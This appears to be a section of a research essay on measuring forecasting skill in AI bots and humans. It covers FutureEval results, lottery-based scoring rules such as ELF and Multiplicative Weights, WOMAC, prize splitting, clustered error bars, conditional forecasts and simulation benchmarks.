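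In November 2026, Alexander wrote that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. He thinks the open problem is how well they do on other kinds of questions, starting with conditional ones, such as how a Democratic win would change the chance of a stock market crash. In Paleka and colleagues' example, an honest forecaster has to answer conditional questions like this to average over the two election results.

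### FutureEval and its question weights

Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of forecasting tournaments for AI systems, or bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, and outside developers could win a share of $50,000. Metaculus released a question every two hours during each week's session and closed it 90 minutes later. The subjects ranged from Tesla's deliveries to global temperatures, and all questions resolved between January and May.

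The bots' rank depended on the sum of their peer scores. Two bots had averages high enough for the top five but finished 21st and 41st because they answered too few questions. Ranking by the sum stops a bot from winning through luck on a handful of questions.

The winner, GreeneiBot2, had an average peer score of 18.9 (95% confidence interval 15.2 to 22.6). The lowest average in the top ten was 13.2 (9.2 to 17.2). With intervals this wide, luck would typically put six or seven points between the best and worst of ten equally good bots, if it affected each bot separately. The actual gap was 5.7 points, so the order of the top ten is very weak evidence of which bot is best.

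Metaculus gave some questions a lower weight because their outcomes were likely to be correlated. Ten questions with the same correlation as in the biased-coin example are worth five independent ones, so each should count half as much as an ordinary question. When Metaculus recalculated the bot-only results without weights, the same ten bots stayed on top, and only the 8th and 10th swapped places.

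This suggests that no bot reached the top ten by betting on one of the groups Metaculus had identified, though one could have done so by betting on something Metaculus missed. Weights also can't help if one uncertainty affects every question equally, because halving every weight leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Bots against professionals

Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of the spring questions. Metaculus compared the Pros' median forecast with the median forecast of ten bots, using averages instead for numerical questions. It chose those bots by their results on the other questions, which reduces the winner's curse because luck on one set of questions doesn't usually carry over to another.

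Six of the ten chosen bots were also among the ten best on the Pros' questions. If the rankings were pure luck, the expected overlap would be less than one bot. The best bots therefore either have some real advantage over the rest or made a bet that paid off in both sets of questions, which could happen because both sets covered the same months.

The Pros won by an average of 1.25 points per question, which wasn't statistically significant. A year earlier they had won by 20. They beat the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of the others by larger margins.

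This pattern can arise when one side is more confident. Suppose the bots give 80% and the Pros give 90% to events that happen 85% of the time. The Pros gain 12 points when the event happens and lose 69 when it doesn't, so they win 85% of the questions but do slightly worse on average. The Pros may instead have known more and had a few bad surprises, but counting the questions each side won would have exaggerated their advantage.

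The gap was smaller still in the summer tournament, which had 274 bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pros won by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros beat every bot, compared with nine in spring. The teams' average gap didn't change significantly from spring to summer, so the two seasons are better evidence of near-parity than of further progress by the bots.

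### How exposed each benchmark is

ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard is the easiest of these rankings to top with an extreme bet. It can rank a system after about ten days, on templated questions that resolve on the same few dates. A forecaster who bet on rising share prices would need to be right about the market only once. Developers can also enter several systems, and Torchcast, another forecasting company, held the top three places in July. If a developer entered one system that forecast rising prices and another that forecast falling prices, one would probably do well.

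The tournament leaderboard is safer because it includes market questions and adds a new round every two weeks. A system that makes a new bet in each round will lose some of them. But a system joins the leaderboard after 50 days, when it has only three or four rounds behind it. According to Dominus, the institute found that only about 70% of systems in the top quarter for market questions at that point stay there.

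FutureEval is probably the least exposed to a single uncertainty within one season. Its questions cover many subjects, and Metaculus releases them over about three months. If an important uncertainty resolves in February, a bot can use the result for every question it gets afterwards. FutureEval's larger problem is the number of bots. With 173 or 274 entrants, the winner will usually have been lucky even if every bot is honest. Bots also can't revise a forecast after the 90 minutes are up. They have to keep updating in Metaculus's separate Market Pulse tournaments (Metaculus, 2026), which should stop an honest bot from falling far behind a lucky one.

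Doing well in several contests is better evidence of skill than a high rank in one. Cassi led ForecastBench in July and came sixth in FutureEval's spring tournament. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August Cassi was fourth in the Metaculus Cup, a contest against humans that was still under way. The bot manticAI came fourth in FutureEval and was fifth in the Cup. De Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, still considers such results closer to exhibition matches than to stringent tests against humans.

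However, these contests overlapped in time, and repeated rounds help only if each has new uncertainties. A long rise in share prices, a war that lasts for years or unusually fast AI progress could favour the same systems round after round. The benchmarks also depend mostly on questions that resolve within months. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years ahead, but Good Judgment notes that mainly those with the shortest horizons have resolved so far.

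## Contest rules that reward honest forecasts

No contest can strictly reward honesty if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner, but a contest that also uses a lottery can. Researchers have designed several such lotteries. Other proposals change what organisers score forecasts against, or split the prize among many entrants.

The biased-coin example shows how these rules differ. Suppose a contest has 100 questions and three entrants: an honest forecaster who always says 1/2, and two bettors who always say 2/3 and 1/3. If the highest score wins, the honest forecaster comes first only 4% of the time. The lotteries use the quadratic score, which is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. The honest forecaster scores 0.75 on every question. A bettor averages 0.778 after guessing the coin's bias correctly and 0.667 after guessing wrong, or 0.722 overall.

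### ELF: one lottery for the whole contest

Witkowski and colleagues call their first rule ELF, short for Event Lotteries Forecasting. Each of n entrants starts with a 1/n chance of the prize. ELF then adjusts this chance by comparing the entrant's average score with everyone else's:

chance of winning = 1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n

The adjustments add up to zero, and no chance can fall below zero because every score is between 0 and 1.

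In the earlier example, one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and the other believes it has a 90% chance. When the better Brier score wins, the first can raise her chance of the prize from 20% to 80% by reporting more than 90%. Under ELF, she has a 50.5% chance if she reports her true belief of 80% and a 49.9% chance if she reports 91%. Exaggerating lowers her chance of winning because ELF makes that chance a proper score.

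A simpler lottery would give each entrant a chance of winning equal to their share of the total score, but entrants could then gain by misreporting their beliefs. Suppose someone believes an event has a 50% chance and knows that her only rival will say 100%. If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores zero and she wins with any forecast below 100%. Her forecast therefore affects her chance of winning only if the event happens, and saying 80% instead of 50% raises her overall chance from 71% to 74%. ELF avoids this problem by subtracting the others' scores, which she can't affect, instead of dividing by the total.

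ELF rewards honesty even when questions are correlated, because an entrant's chance of winning depends on their average score, and correlation doesn't change the expected average. Organizers can also run ELF by picking one question at random and holding the lottery on that question alone, so that its correlation with other questions has no effect.

In the biased-coin example, the honest forecaster wins 34.3% of the time. A bettor wins 35.6% of the time after guessing the coin correctly and 30.1% after guessing wrong, for an average of 32.9%. Honesty is the best strategy, but the winner is chosen almost at random. Adding more questions doesn't change these figures.

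Larger contests are even more random, because ELF never gives anyone more than a 2/n chance of winning against a field of n forecasters, themselves included. In a field of 100, a perfect forecaster whose rivals were all certain of the wrong answers would win only 2% of the time. Someone whose average score was 0.05 better than the others' would win 1.05% of the time.

This weakness is hard to avoid. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two forecasters and one question, no truthful rule can pick the more accurate forecaster more often than ELF does, under mild conditions. The rule must treat entrants alike, respond smoothly to their forecasts and always favour the more accurate one. They also show that no truthful rule meeting these conditions can rank accuracy by the log score, because that score has no lower limit.

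### I-ELF: one lottery for each question

Under their second rule, I-ELF, each question has its own ELF lottery, and whoever wins the most lotteries gets the prize. A better forecaster has a slightly higher chance of winning each lottery, and over enough independent questions this small advantage decides the contest.

With 100 questions in the biased-coin example, the honest forecaster wins about 37% of the time and each bettor about 31%. If each question were an independent fair coin toss, the honest forecaster would win about 40% of the time. The lotteries add so much luck that sharing a coin across questions barely changes the honest forecaster's chances.

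With 10,000 questions, the honest forecaster wins about 92% of the time if the questions are independent, but only about 5% of the time if they all depend on one coin flip. When they all depend on one flip, the bettor who guessed it correctly has a small advantage in every lottery, so I-ELF reliably picks that bettor.

Honesty also stops being the best strategy. Suppose three entrants all forecast 1/2, so each has a 1/3 chance of winning. If one switches to 2/3, that entrant's chance falls to about 28% with 100 questions but rises to about 46% with 10,000. Witkowski and colleagues prove that I-ELF is truthful only for entrants who believe that learning about one question wouldn't change their beliefs about any other.

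No rule can reliably identify the best forecaster under every kind of correlation. Suppose one forecaster says 40% on every question, another says 60%, and the questions always resolve the same way. One of them has the probability exactly right, but the organiser doesn't know which. The organiser's best strategy is to pick the 60% forecaster if the questions resolve Yes and the 40% forecaster if they resolve No. This picks the right forecaster 60% of the time, however many questions there are.

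### Multiplicative Weights

Another kind of lottery comes from online learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program repeatedly chooses whose advice to follow. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) shows that standard online learning methods can also run a forecasting contest. One of them, Multiplicative Weights, gives each entrant a chance of winning proportional to

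exp(η × total score),

where η is a small constant that the organiser chooses.

Suppose η is 0.01. After 100 questions, the bettor who guessed the coin correctly is about 2.8 points ahead of the honest forecaster, and the other bettor is about 8.3 points behind. If the honest forecaster's weight is 1, the bettors' weights are about 1.03 and 0.92. The honest forecaster wins 33.9% of the time, and each bettor wins 33.0% on average.

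A larger constant makes the score matter more. The table shows how this affects the honest forecaster's chance of winning.

| Constant η, 100 questions | One hidden coin | Independent fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 34% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 39% |
| 1 | 12% | 76% |
| Highest score wins | 4% | 91% |

A constant large enough to identify the best forecaster when questions are independent also makes it easy for a lucky bettor to win when questions are correlated. Adding questions has much the same effect as raising the constant, because it widens the gaps between total scores. The next table shows the honest forecaster's chance of winning under each rule.

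| Rule | 100 questions, one hidden coin | 10,000 questions, one hidden coin | 10,000 independent fair coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 4% | about 0% | about 100% |
| ELF | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| I-ELF | 37% | 5% | 92% |
| Multiplicative Weights (η = 0.01) | 34% | 6% | 89% |

ELF is the only one of the four that never favours the bettors, and it achieves this by hardly favouring anyone.

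Letting people update their forecasts would help much more than changing the lottery. If the 10,000 questions resolved one at a time, an honest forecaster who learned from each answer would finish only about 0.3 points behind the lucky bettor. Multiplicative Weights would then give each about a 50% chance of winning. But organisers often want everyone to forecast at the same time. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, only forecasts in place on 17 January counted towards the rankings and the $10,000 prize pool.

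### What the theorem for correlated events requires

Multiplicative Weights is only approximately truthful. Frongillo and colleagues prove that, if η is small enough, an entrant's best forecast is within (3b + 1)η + c of their true belief, where b is the size of a block of strongly related questions and c limits how far outcomes outside a block can move the probability of a question inside it.

For independent questions, b is 1 and c is 0, so with η = 0.01 no forecaster should misreport by more than four percentage points. In the biased-coin example, c is 1/6 when b is 1, so the limit rises to about 21 points. This limit does not rule out reporting 2/3 instead of 1/2, a difference of about 17 points.

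Their main theorem says how many questions are enough to find a good forecaster. With n entrants, Multiplicative Weights picks someone whose accuracy is within ε of the best, with a failure chance of at most δ, if the number of questions is at least

400 b² ln(8n/δ) / ε².

Accuracy here means 1 minus the average squared distance between a forecaster's beliefs and the true probabilities. With 100 entrants, an error ε of 0.05 and a failure chance of 0.05, the formula gives about 1.5 million questions if b is 1. If b is 10, it gives about 155 million, 100 times as many. ForecastBench releases 500 questions every two weeks, so it would need more than a century to reach even the smaller figure.

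These numbers are enough to guarantee success in the worst case, but they don't estimate what a real contest needs. The theorem sets η to ε/(80b), which is 0.000625 when ε is 0.05 and b is 1. With that constant, about 240,000 independent questions would be enough if everyone forecast honestly and luck evened out.

Even so, the conditions are demanding. The theorem requires c to be at most ε/20, so the outcomes outside a question's block can change its probability by at most a quarter of a percentage point. In the biased-coin example, those outcomes can change it by almost 17 points, so the theorem would not apply however many questions the contest had.

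An error of 0.05 is also larger than it seems. Someone who says 2/3 when the right answer is 1/2 has an accuracy only 0.028 below the best, so they would still count as a good forecaster under the theorem. Setting ε just below 0.028 would exclude such people, but it would raise the requirement to about 5 million independent questions.

Multiplicative Weights copes well with large fields because the number of questions it requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of entrants. Going from 100 entrants to 10,000 raises it by about half. For I-ELF, Witkowski and colleagues prove a corresponding bound of about 65 million questions for 100 entrants, if the best entrant is 0.05 more accurate than the runner-up. The bound grows roughly with the square of the number of entrants, although later work has found that I-ELF needs fewer questions than this.

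### WOMAC: scoring forecasts against the best forecasters

In *WOMAC* ("Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd"), Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to reduce luck without a lottery. Their method compares each forecast with the average forecast on the same question from the other entrants who had the best Brier scores in the contest. The entrant whose forecasts are closest to these averages wins.

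Suppose an event with a true probability of 5% happens anyway. A forecaster who said 6% gets a terrible Brier score of 0.88. If the best of the other forecasters averaged 4%, WOMAC gives a penalty of only 0.02², or 0.0004.

This could also improve incentives. Srinivasan and colleagues show that if organisers could score forecasts against the true probabilities, honest forecasting would be an equilibrium for a wide range of beliefs. But they don't prove the same for WOMAC, which only estimates those probabilities.

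The theoretical results for WOMAC assume that questions are independent and that forecasters' errors on each question are independent. The biased-coin example breaks the first assumption. Suppose ten people say 2/3, ten say 1/3 and ten say 1/2, and WOMAC uses the top 5% of each person's rivals. If the coin favours Yes, the people who said 2/3 will almost always have the best Brier scores, so WOMAC scores everyone against 2/3 and one of them wins. An honest forecaster, who said 1/2, wins only when that group has the best Brier scores, which is still 4% of the time.

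Like reciprocal scoring, WOMAC can penalize someone who knows more than everyone else. An entrant who had found out how the coin fell would come last if all the others said 1/2.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on the 2023 Astral Codex Ten contest, using the 1,683 people who answered all 50 questions. They repeatedly scored everyone on a random sample of 5 to 40 questions and checked how well those scores predicted Brier scores on ten other questions. WOMAC predicted them better than ordinary Brier scores did, both in this contest and in a second one with 304 people and 58 questions. Averaging roughly the top 5% of forecasters worked best, and the size of the field made little difference.

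This is good evidence that WOMAC removes some of the luck that affects questions separately. It is weaker evidence about skill, because all the questions in the first test were about the same year. Someone who had made a lucky bet on how 2023 would go could have done well on both the sample and the ten remaining questions. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest fitting WOMAC separately to each group of related questions, but this can't help if one uncertainty affects all the questions. Past contests also can't show how people would forecast if they knew the organiser was using WOMAC.

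### Sharing the prize pool

Metaculus splits the prize among entrants. According to its scoring FAQ, each entrant's share is proportional to the square of their total peer score, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing.

Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example with a $1,000 prize pool. Three forecasters have total scores of 1,200, 600 and 300, and two others have negative totals. The first three get $762, $190 and $48. Metaculus no longer pays prizes below $50 in newer tournaments, so the third forecaster would now get nothing.

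Paying forecasters in proportion to their squared scores rewards variance. Someone certain to finish with 600 points gets a payment proportional to 360,000. If they gamble on an even chance of 0 or 1,000 points, their average score drops to 500, but their average payment rises to 500,000 on the same scale (assuming the field is large enough that their own score hardly affects the total). Paying nothing for negative scores also encourages gambling, because a forecaster who is already below zero loses no money by falling further.

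Metaculus says its formula is "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions. The expected square of a forecaster's total score equals the square of their expected total plus the variance of that total, and the variance rewards gambling. If a forecaster averages 10 points per question with a standard deviation of 60, variance accounts for 26% of their expected payment after 100 independent questions. After 10,000, it accounts for less than 0.4%, because the squared expected total grows much faster than the variance.

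This no longer holds when the questions share an uncertainty, because the variance then grows as fast as the squared average. In the biased-coin example with 100 questions, the honest forecaster has a total peer score of 589. A bettor averages about 1,440 after a correct guess and about −2,030 after a wrong one. The honest forecaster receives about 19% of the prize pool on average, and each bettor receives about 41%.

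That is better for the honest forecaster than a single prize, but each bettor still earns more than twice as much. Dropping the square and making shares proportional to positive scores would give the honest forecaster about 31% and each bettor about 34%. The bettors would keep a small advantage because a negative score would earn them nothing rather than lose them money.

Metaculus considered proportional shares but found that they spread the money too thinly, as Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring*. Its previous formula, based on the exponential of the score, sometimes gave one person more than 90% of the pool. In past tournaments, squaring the scores would have given an average of 21% to the best forecaster and 73% to the top ten together, compared with 41% and 61% under the old formula. Another advantage of squared peer scores is that adding very easy questions doesn't change anyone's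 share.

To remove the incentive to gamble, an organiser could divide the prize pool in proportion to each forecaster's chance of winning under ELF. In the biased-coin example, a $1,000 pool would give the honest forecaster $343 and each bettor an average of $329. This needs no lottery, and people who want to maximise their expected winnings would do best by forecasting honestly. But with 100 entrants and a $10,000 pool, nobody could earn more than $200, and a forecaster whose average score was 0.05 better than the others' would earn $105, compared with $100 under an equal split.

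Trading contests face a similar problem, because traders can make losses but prizes can't be negative. Manifold Markets' *Trading tournament payouts* proposes adjusting each trader's profit before splitting the prize pool. The formula favours profits spread over many markets and days, and divides profit by its day-to-day variation. Doubling every stake therefore no longer helps, because it doubles both the profit and the variation.

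A trader who bet on the same side of an election in every market could still do well under this formula if prices moved steadily in their favour. If the markets jumped together on election night, the trader's results would look volatile and they would lose much of the reward. The formula's practical performance "remains to be seen", according to the proposal.

### Why organisers avoid lotteries

Srinivasan and colleagues know of no meaningful competition that has used ELF or the lotteries based on online learning. They say organisers still strongly prefer to give the prize to the highest scorer, partly because the alternatives rely on randomness. Under ELF, an organiser might have to explain why someone who came 60th won the prize. Witkowski and colleagues add that one large prize attracts more publicity than many small payments and is simpler to pay.

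Sempere and a coauthor suggest a simpler lottery that gives forecasters more tickets for better scores. A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds forecasting platforms, commented on their article that the company had tried rewards of this kind and that they seemed somewhat helpful.

It is hard to decide how many extra tickets a better score should earn. If it earns very few, people have little reason to do more than copy the crowd's forecast, but if it earns very many, they again have a reason to gamble. An organiser faces the same choice when setting the constant in Multiplicative Weights.

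The ordinary rule may be good enough in some contests. Monroe and colleagues found that two rivals will forecast roughly honestly when the questions are independent and neither rival is a clear favourite. An organiser with two similarly skilled finalists and a moderate number of unrelated questions may therefore gain little from a lottery. With very many questions, though, even a small difference in skill would make one finalist a clear favourite.

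A lottery also works only if forecasters care about the prize. If the organiser still publishes a ranking by score, anyone who wants to top it has the same reason to gamble as before. Zach Stein-Perlman wanted "eternal glory" in the 2022 contest, and a raffle for the prize money wouldn't have changed that.

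## Measuring skill when the world runs only once

Organisers can also keep the prizes as they are and try to measure skill better. This is hard because every question resolves only once. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that the ideal forecast is a probability, but the only evidence for judging it is whether the event happens. Asking more questions makes up for this only if they don't all depend on the same uncertainty.

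### Giving related questions less weight

In 2024, Metaculus proposed giving related questions less weight in its AI tournaments. One example was a set of 15 questions about whether different countries would confirm infections with a type of mpox that year. Many would resolve Yes if the disease spread, and most would resolve No if it didn't, so the set should count for more than one question but less than 15 independent ones.

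For a group of N logically related questions, such as whether a figure will exceed 1, 2 or 3, Metaculus gave each question a weight of

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1).

Three questions get a weight of 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total, and 100 questions would get about 6.6. That is fairly close to the biased-coin example, where 100 questions are worth 8.3 independent ones. But the formula ignores how strongly the questions are correlated, and Metaculus acknowledges that people can reasonably disagree about the weights.

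The weights greatly changed the standings partway through the first tournament. One bot rose from 13th to 6th because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms counted for less. Another fell from 18th to 36th, even though it had forecast on more than 100 questions.

Giving less weight to questions that depend on the hidden coin reduces the advantage of a bettor who guesses it correctly. Suppose a contest has 100 such questions and 100 independent ones with a true chance of 80%. On the independent questions, the honest forecaster says 80% and the bettor says 70%. If the bettor guesses the coin correctly, they gain about 5.7 nats on the first set and lose about 2.6 on the second, so the honest forecaster has about a 21% chance of finishing ahead. If each coin question gets a weight of 1/12, so that together they count as 8.3 questions, the honest forecaster's chance rises to about 83%.

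Weighting questions can stop one event from dominating a contest, but we can't use it to tell who forecast that event better. The forecaster who gave the winning side a higher probability still gets the better score, even if the other forecaster's probability was exactly right.

### Error bars for clusters of questions

A standard error measures how much luck typically changes an average score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating it by cluster when questions come in related groups. To compare two forecasters on n questions, let d be the gap between their scores on a question and d̄ the average gap. The clustered standard error is

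(1/n) √[ sum over clusters of (sum of d − d̄ within the cluster)² ].

If the gaps within a cluster mostly favour the same forecaster, the error grows because they add up, whereas unrelated gaps would mostly cancel out. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

The formula fails when there are very few clusters. With only one, the standard error is zero, because deviations from an average add up to zero. If every question was about the same election and an organiser put them all into one cluster, the result would look perfectly precise.

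Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how unreliable error bars can be when tasks come from only a few sources. He used SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 programming tasks come from 12 software projects. He drew sets of 40 tasks from a few projects at a time and calculated error bars by resampling whole projects. The error bars should have contained an AI system's score on the full benchmark 95% of the time, but they did so 82% of the time with four projects, 53% with two, and never with one.

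Qiu's solution is to use earlier results to estimate the differences between projects. He widened the ordinary error bars using the results of ten other AI systems, and the wider bars contained the full score 94% to 95% of the time, even when all the tasks came from one project.

Forecasting organisers could do something similar with past elections. In the biased-coin example with 1,000 questions, a bettor who guessed correctly leads by an average of 0.057 nats per question, which looks conclusive against an ordinary standard error of about 0.010. But if similar bettors in earlier contests sometimes led by as much and sometimes trailed by even more, the organiser would know that the lead could easily be luck. This requires records from enough earlier elections.

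It can also be hard to tell which questions have related outcomes. Bosse and colleagues generated 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025 and tried to make the outcomes as independent as possible. An AI model compared random pairs on the same topic and rated only 2% of them as quite similar. But different questions can still share an uncertainty. The set included questions on whether the Atlantic hurricane season would have at least 15 named storms, whether it would have at least four major hurricanes, and whether the storms' total energy would pass a threshold. All three outcomes depended on how active the season was.

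Bosse and colleagues calculated their error bars by resampling individual questions, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first in all 10,000 resamples. So its lead didn't depend on luck with a few questions, but it could still have come from luck on something that affected many questions at once, such as that autumn's US government shutdown.

### Testing over separate periods

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several periods that don't overlap. They stress that the date of the forecasts has to change, not just the date when the questions resolve. Forecasts made in September 2024 about spring and autumn 2025 all depend on the same presidential election, so a lucky guess about the winner improves the scores for both seasons.

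Suppose each period has its own hidden coin and enough questions that luck on individual ones evens out. A bettor loses about three times as much from a wrong guess as they gain from a correct one, so they have to guess correctly in more than about 75% of periods to beat the honest forecaster overall. Over ten periods, that means at least eight correct guesses, which happens about 5% of the time.

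This test works well for one bettor chosen in advance, but not for the best of many bettors. The table assumes that the bettors guess independently.

| Periods | Correct guesses needed | Chance for one bettor | Chance that at least one of 100 bettors succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6% | 45% |
| 40 | 31 | 0.03% | 3% |

If each period needs its own US presidential election, 40 periods would take 160 years. A quicker method is to find the leader after ten periods and then test only that forecaster on ten new ones. A bettor who led by luck would again have only a 5% chance of beating the honest forecaster in the new periods.

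AI models may not stay in use long enough to be tested over 20 seasons. Metaculus now runs about three seasons of FutureEval a year, so that would take almost seven years. One of Metaculus's own bots, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, came fourth in the first tournament in 2024. In the next three, its bots using o1-preview, o1 and o3 came sixth, first and second. These are good results for Metaculus's method, but each came from a different model.

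### Risk-adjusted scores

Paleka and colleagues also mention risk-adjusted returns, which investors use to account for gambling. The best-known measure, the Sharpe ratio, divides an investor's average gain over a safe investment by the standard deviation of that gain. As with Manifold's proposed payout formula, doubling every stake doesn't improve the score.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) applies the Sharpe ratio to AI models on Prophet Arena, a benchmark that uses live prediction market questions. The highest ratio was −0.013, for OpenAI's o3, so every model lost money on average. When two models have the same average loss, the one that gambles more has the higher Sharpe ratio. For example, a model that loses an average of 2 cents per dollar has a ratio of −0.10 if its standard deviation is 20 cents, and −0.05 if it is 40 cents.

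Applying the ratio to forecasting scores creates the opposite problem. Suppose someone believes that each of many independent events has an 80% chance, and the organiser measures how much their Brier score improves on that of a 50% forecast. If they honestly say 80%, the average improvement is 0.09 and the standard deviation is 0.24, a ratio of about 0.38. If they say 55%, the average improvement falls to 0.0275, but the standard deviation falls to 0.04, so the ratio rises to about 0.69. The best strategy is to say barely more than 50%, so the ratio rewards understated confidence even though the Brier score is proper.

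An organiser who measures risk by how much scores vary between questions in one period will miss the risk of the shared outcome going the other way. Variation between periods includes that risk, but a bettor who has guessed correctly in every period so far will still look almost free of risk.

### Asking for conditional forecasts

An organiser could also ask for separate forecasts for each outcome of an event that affects several questions. Before an election, forecasters could give the chance that the Republican wins, the chance that student loan payments resume if the Republican wins, and the chance that they resume if the Democrat wins. After the election, the organiser would score the forecast of the winner and the loan forecast for the side that won.

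Scoring conditional forecasts rewards people for knowing how events are linked. In the earlier example of a toss-up election, loan payments have a 90% chance of resuming under a Republican and a 20% chance under a Democrat. One forecaster knows this, while another thinks the election makes no difference and gives 55% in both cases. On an ordinary question, both would say 55% and get the same score. With conditional forecasts, the first has an expected Brier score of about 0.13 and the second about 0.25.

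In the biased-coin example, an honest forecaster would say 2/3 for one side of the coin and 1/3 for the other. Once the organiser reveals the coin, they score as well on the questions as a bettor who guessed correctly. The bettor can then gain only on the forecast of the coin itself, by at most 0.69 nats, the same limit as when questions resolve one at a time.

A bettor can still gamble on the coin. Someone who gives one side 99% scores 0.68 nats more than an honest forecaster who says 50% if that side comes up, and 3.9 nats less if it doesn't. The organiser could make the gamble pointless by leaving this forecast out of the ranking, but then nobody would get credit for knowing who is likely to win an election.

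Conditional forecasts also take a lot of work. With one shared yes-or-no uncertainty, 100 questions require 200 conditional forecasts. With five, there are 32 possible combinations and 3,200 forecasts, of which the organiser can score only 100. Forecasters have little reason to think carefully about the unlikely combinations, because improving the forecasts for a combination with a 1% chance of happening is worth, on average, only a hundredth as much as improving forecasts that the organiser is certain to score.

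The organiser also has to identify the important uncertainties in advance. Few people writing questions in mid-2019 would have asked for separate forecasts with and without a pandemic. Some uncertainties never resolve clearly. Everyone knows who won an election, but the organiser would have to define what counts as fast AI progress.

### Replaying a simulated world

Researchers can run the same simulated world as often as they like. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 AI models on three simulators: Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity; FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete; and Starsim, which models epidemics.

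The researchers ran each simulated world partway, saved a snapshot, and gave the models a written report on the world so far. They replayed each world from its snapshot about 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event happened is an estimate of its true probability, q. A model that forecasts f gets an excess Brier score of (f − q)², where lower is better.

This removes most of the luck from the score. If a model correctly gives an event a 30% chance, its ordinary Brier score is 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Its excess score is almost zero in both cases, because the estimate from 1,000 replays is typically within one or two percentage points of the true probability.

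In the biased-coin example, suppose the simulator tosses the hidden coin after the snapshot. About half the replays then favour Yes and half favour No, so the estimated probability that each question resolves Yes is about 1/2. The honest forecaster has an excess score of 0 and both bettors have 0.028, so neither bettor can gain from a lucky toss.

If the simulator tosses the coin before the snapshot and the report doesn't mention it, the coin lands the same way in every replay. If it favours Yes, the estimated probability is 2/3. The bettor who said 2/3 now has an excess score of 0, the honest forecaster has 0.028, and the other bettor has 0.111.

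The models in ForecastBench-Sim face this problem to some extent, because the replays start from the full state of the simulator and the models see only a report. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this may make some of the models' errors unavoidable. But they used 27 different worlds, so a model would have to guess the hidden facts correctly many times to gain much. When they randomly split the worlds in half, the models ranked very similarly in both halves, with an average correlation of 0.94.

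### How well the models forecast

The table shows how many models beat a simple baseline, which used only what had happened in other worlds from the same simulator. One model didn't answer enough of the vaccination questions to count.

| Simulator | What the models forecast | Models that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Micropolis | Events with a 5–95% chance | 17 of 24 |
| Micropolis | Events with a chance of 5% or less | 16 of 24 |
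| FreeCiv | Events with a 5–95% chance | 0 of 24 |
| FreeCiv | Events with a chance of 5% or less | 9 of 24 |
| FreeCiv | Events, after learning a new fact | 0 of 24 |
| Starsim | Infections without vaccination | 19 of 24 |
| Starsim | Infections with vaccination | 23 of 23 |

Every model overestimated the probability of the rare events in Micropolis, which averaged 1.5%. The models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. In Starsim without vaccination, only seven models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used the report alone. Missing information therefore can't explain all the models' errors.

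The FreeCiv questions also tested conditional forecasts. After making a forecast, a model received one fact about the next 30 turns, such as that a civilisation would lose three cities, and forecast again. When the fact mattered, the models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction but often by the wrong amount, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. Models like these would probably have trouble working out how an election result should change their other forecasts.

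### Whether skill in simulations carries over

Models that did well in the simulations also tended to do well on two real-world leaderboards, FutureEval and Prophet Arena, where the correlations between the rankings were 0.90 and 0.86. The correlation for ForecastBench was only 0.37.

More capable models are better at almost everything, which may explain much of this agreement. The simulation scores correlated at 0.86 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks. After the researchers adjusted for this index, the correlations with the three leaderboards were 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and none was clearly different from zero. So there is little evidence yet that the simulations measure a forecasting skill that is separate from general capability and also applies to real events.

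Lee and colleagues did find that models set their upper estimates too low in both a simulated game and real-world data. When a model gives an outcome a 25% chance of exceeding a number, such outcomes should exceed it about a quarter of the time. In the game, FreeCiv, outcomes 150 turns ahead did so 56% of the time. The researchers then asked models to forecast measles cases in US states between 1928 and 1962, and outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded the number 82% of the time. This suggests that simulations can reveal real weaknesses, but a shared weakness doesn't show that good forecasters in one setting are good in the other.

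The simulations also partly measure knowledge of particular games. Lee and colleagues gave the models 206 true-or-false statements about how Micropolis works. Models that scored higher also made better forecasts about events with a 5–95% chance, even after the researchers adjusted for general capability. That knowledge is unlikely to help much in forecasting an election. No one has yet tested whether training models on simulated worlds would improve their forecasts of real events.

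Simulations should be good at exposing habitually overconfident forecasters, who will make the same mistake in many simulated worlds. They are less useful for catching deliberate gamblers. A developer has no reason to make a system gamble when it is scored against true probabilities, so the system could forecast honestly in the simulation and still bet on one side of an election in a contest where only first place counts.
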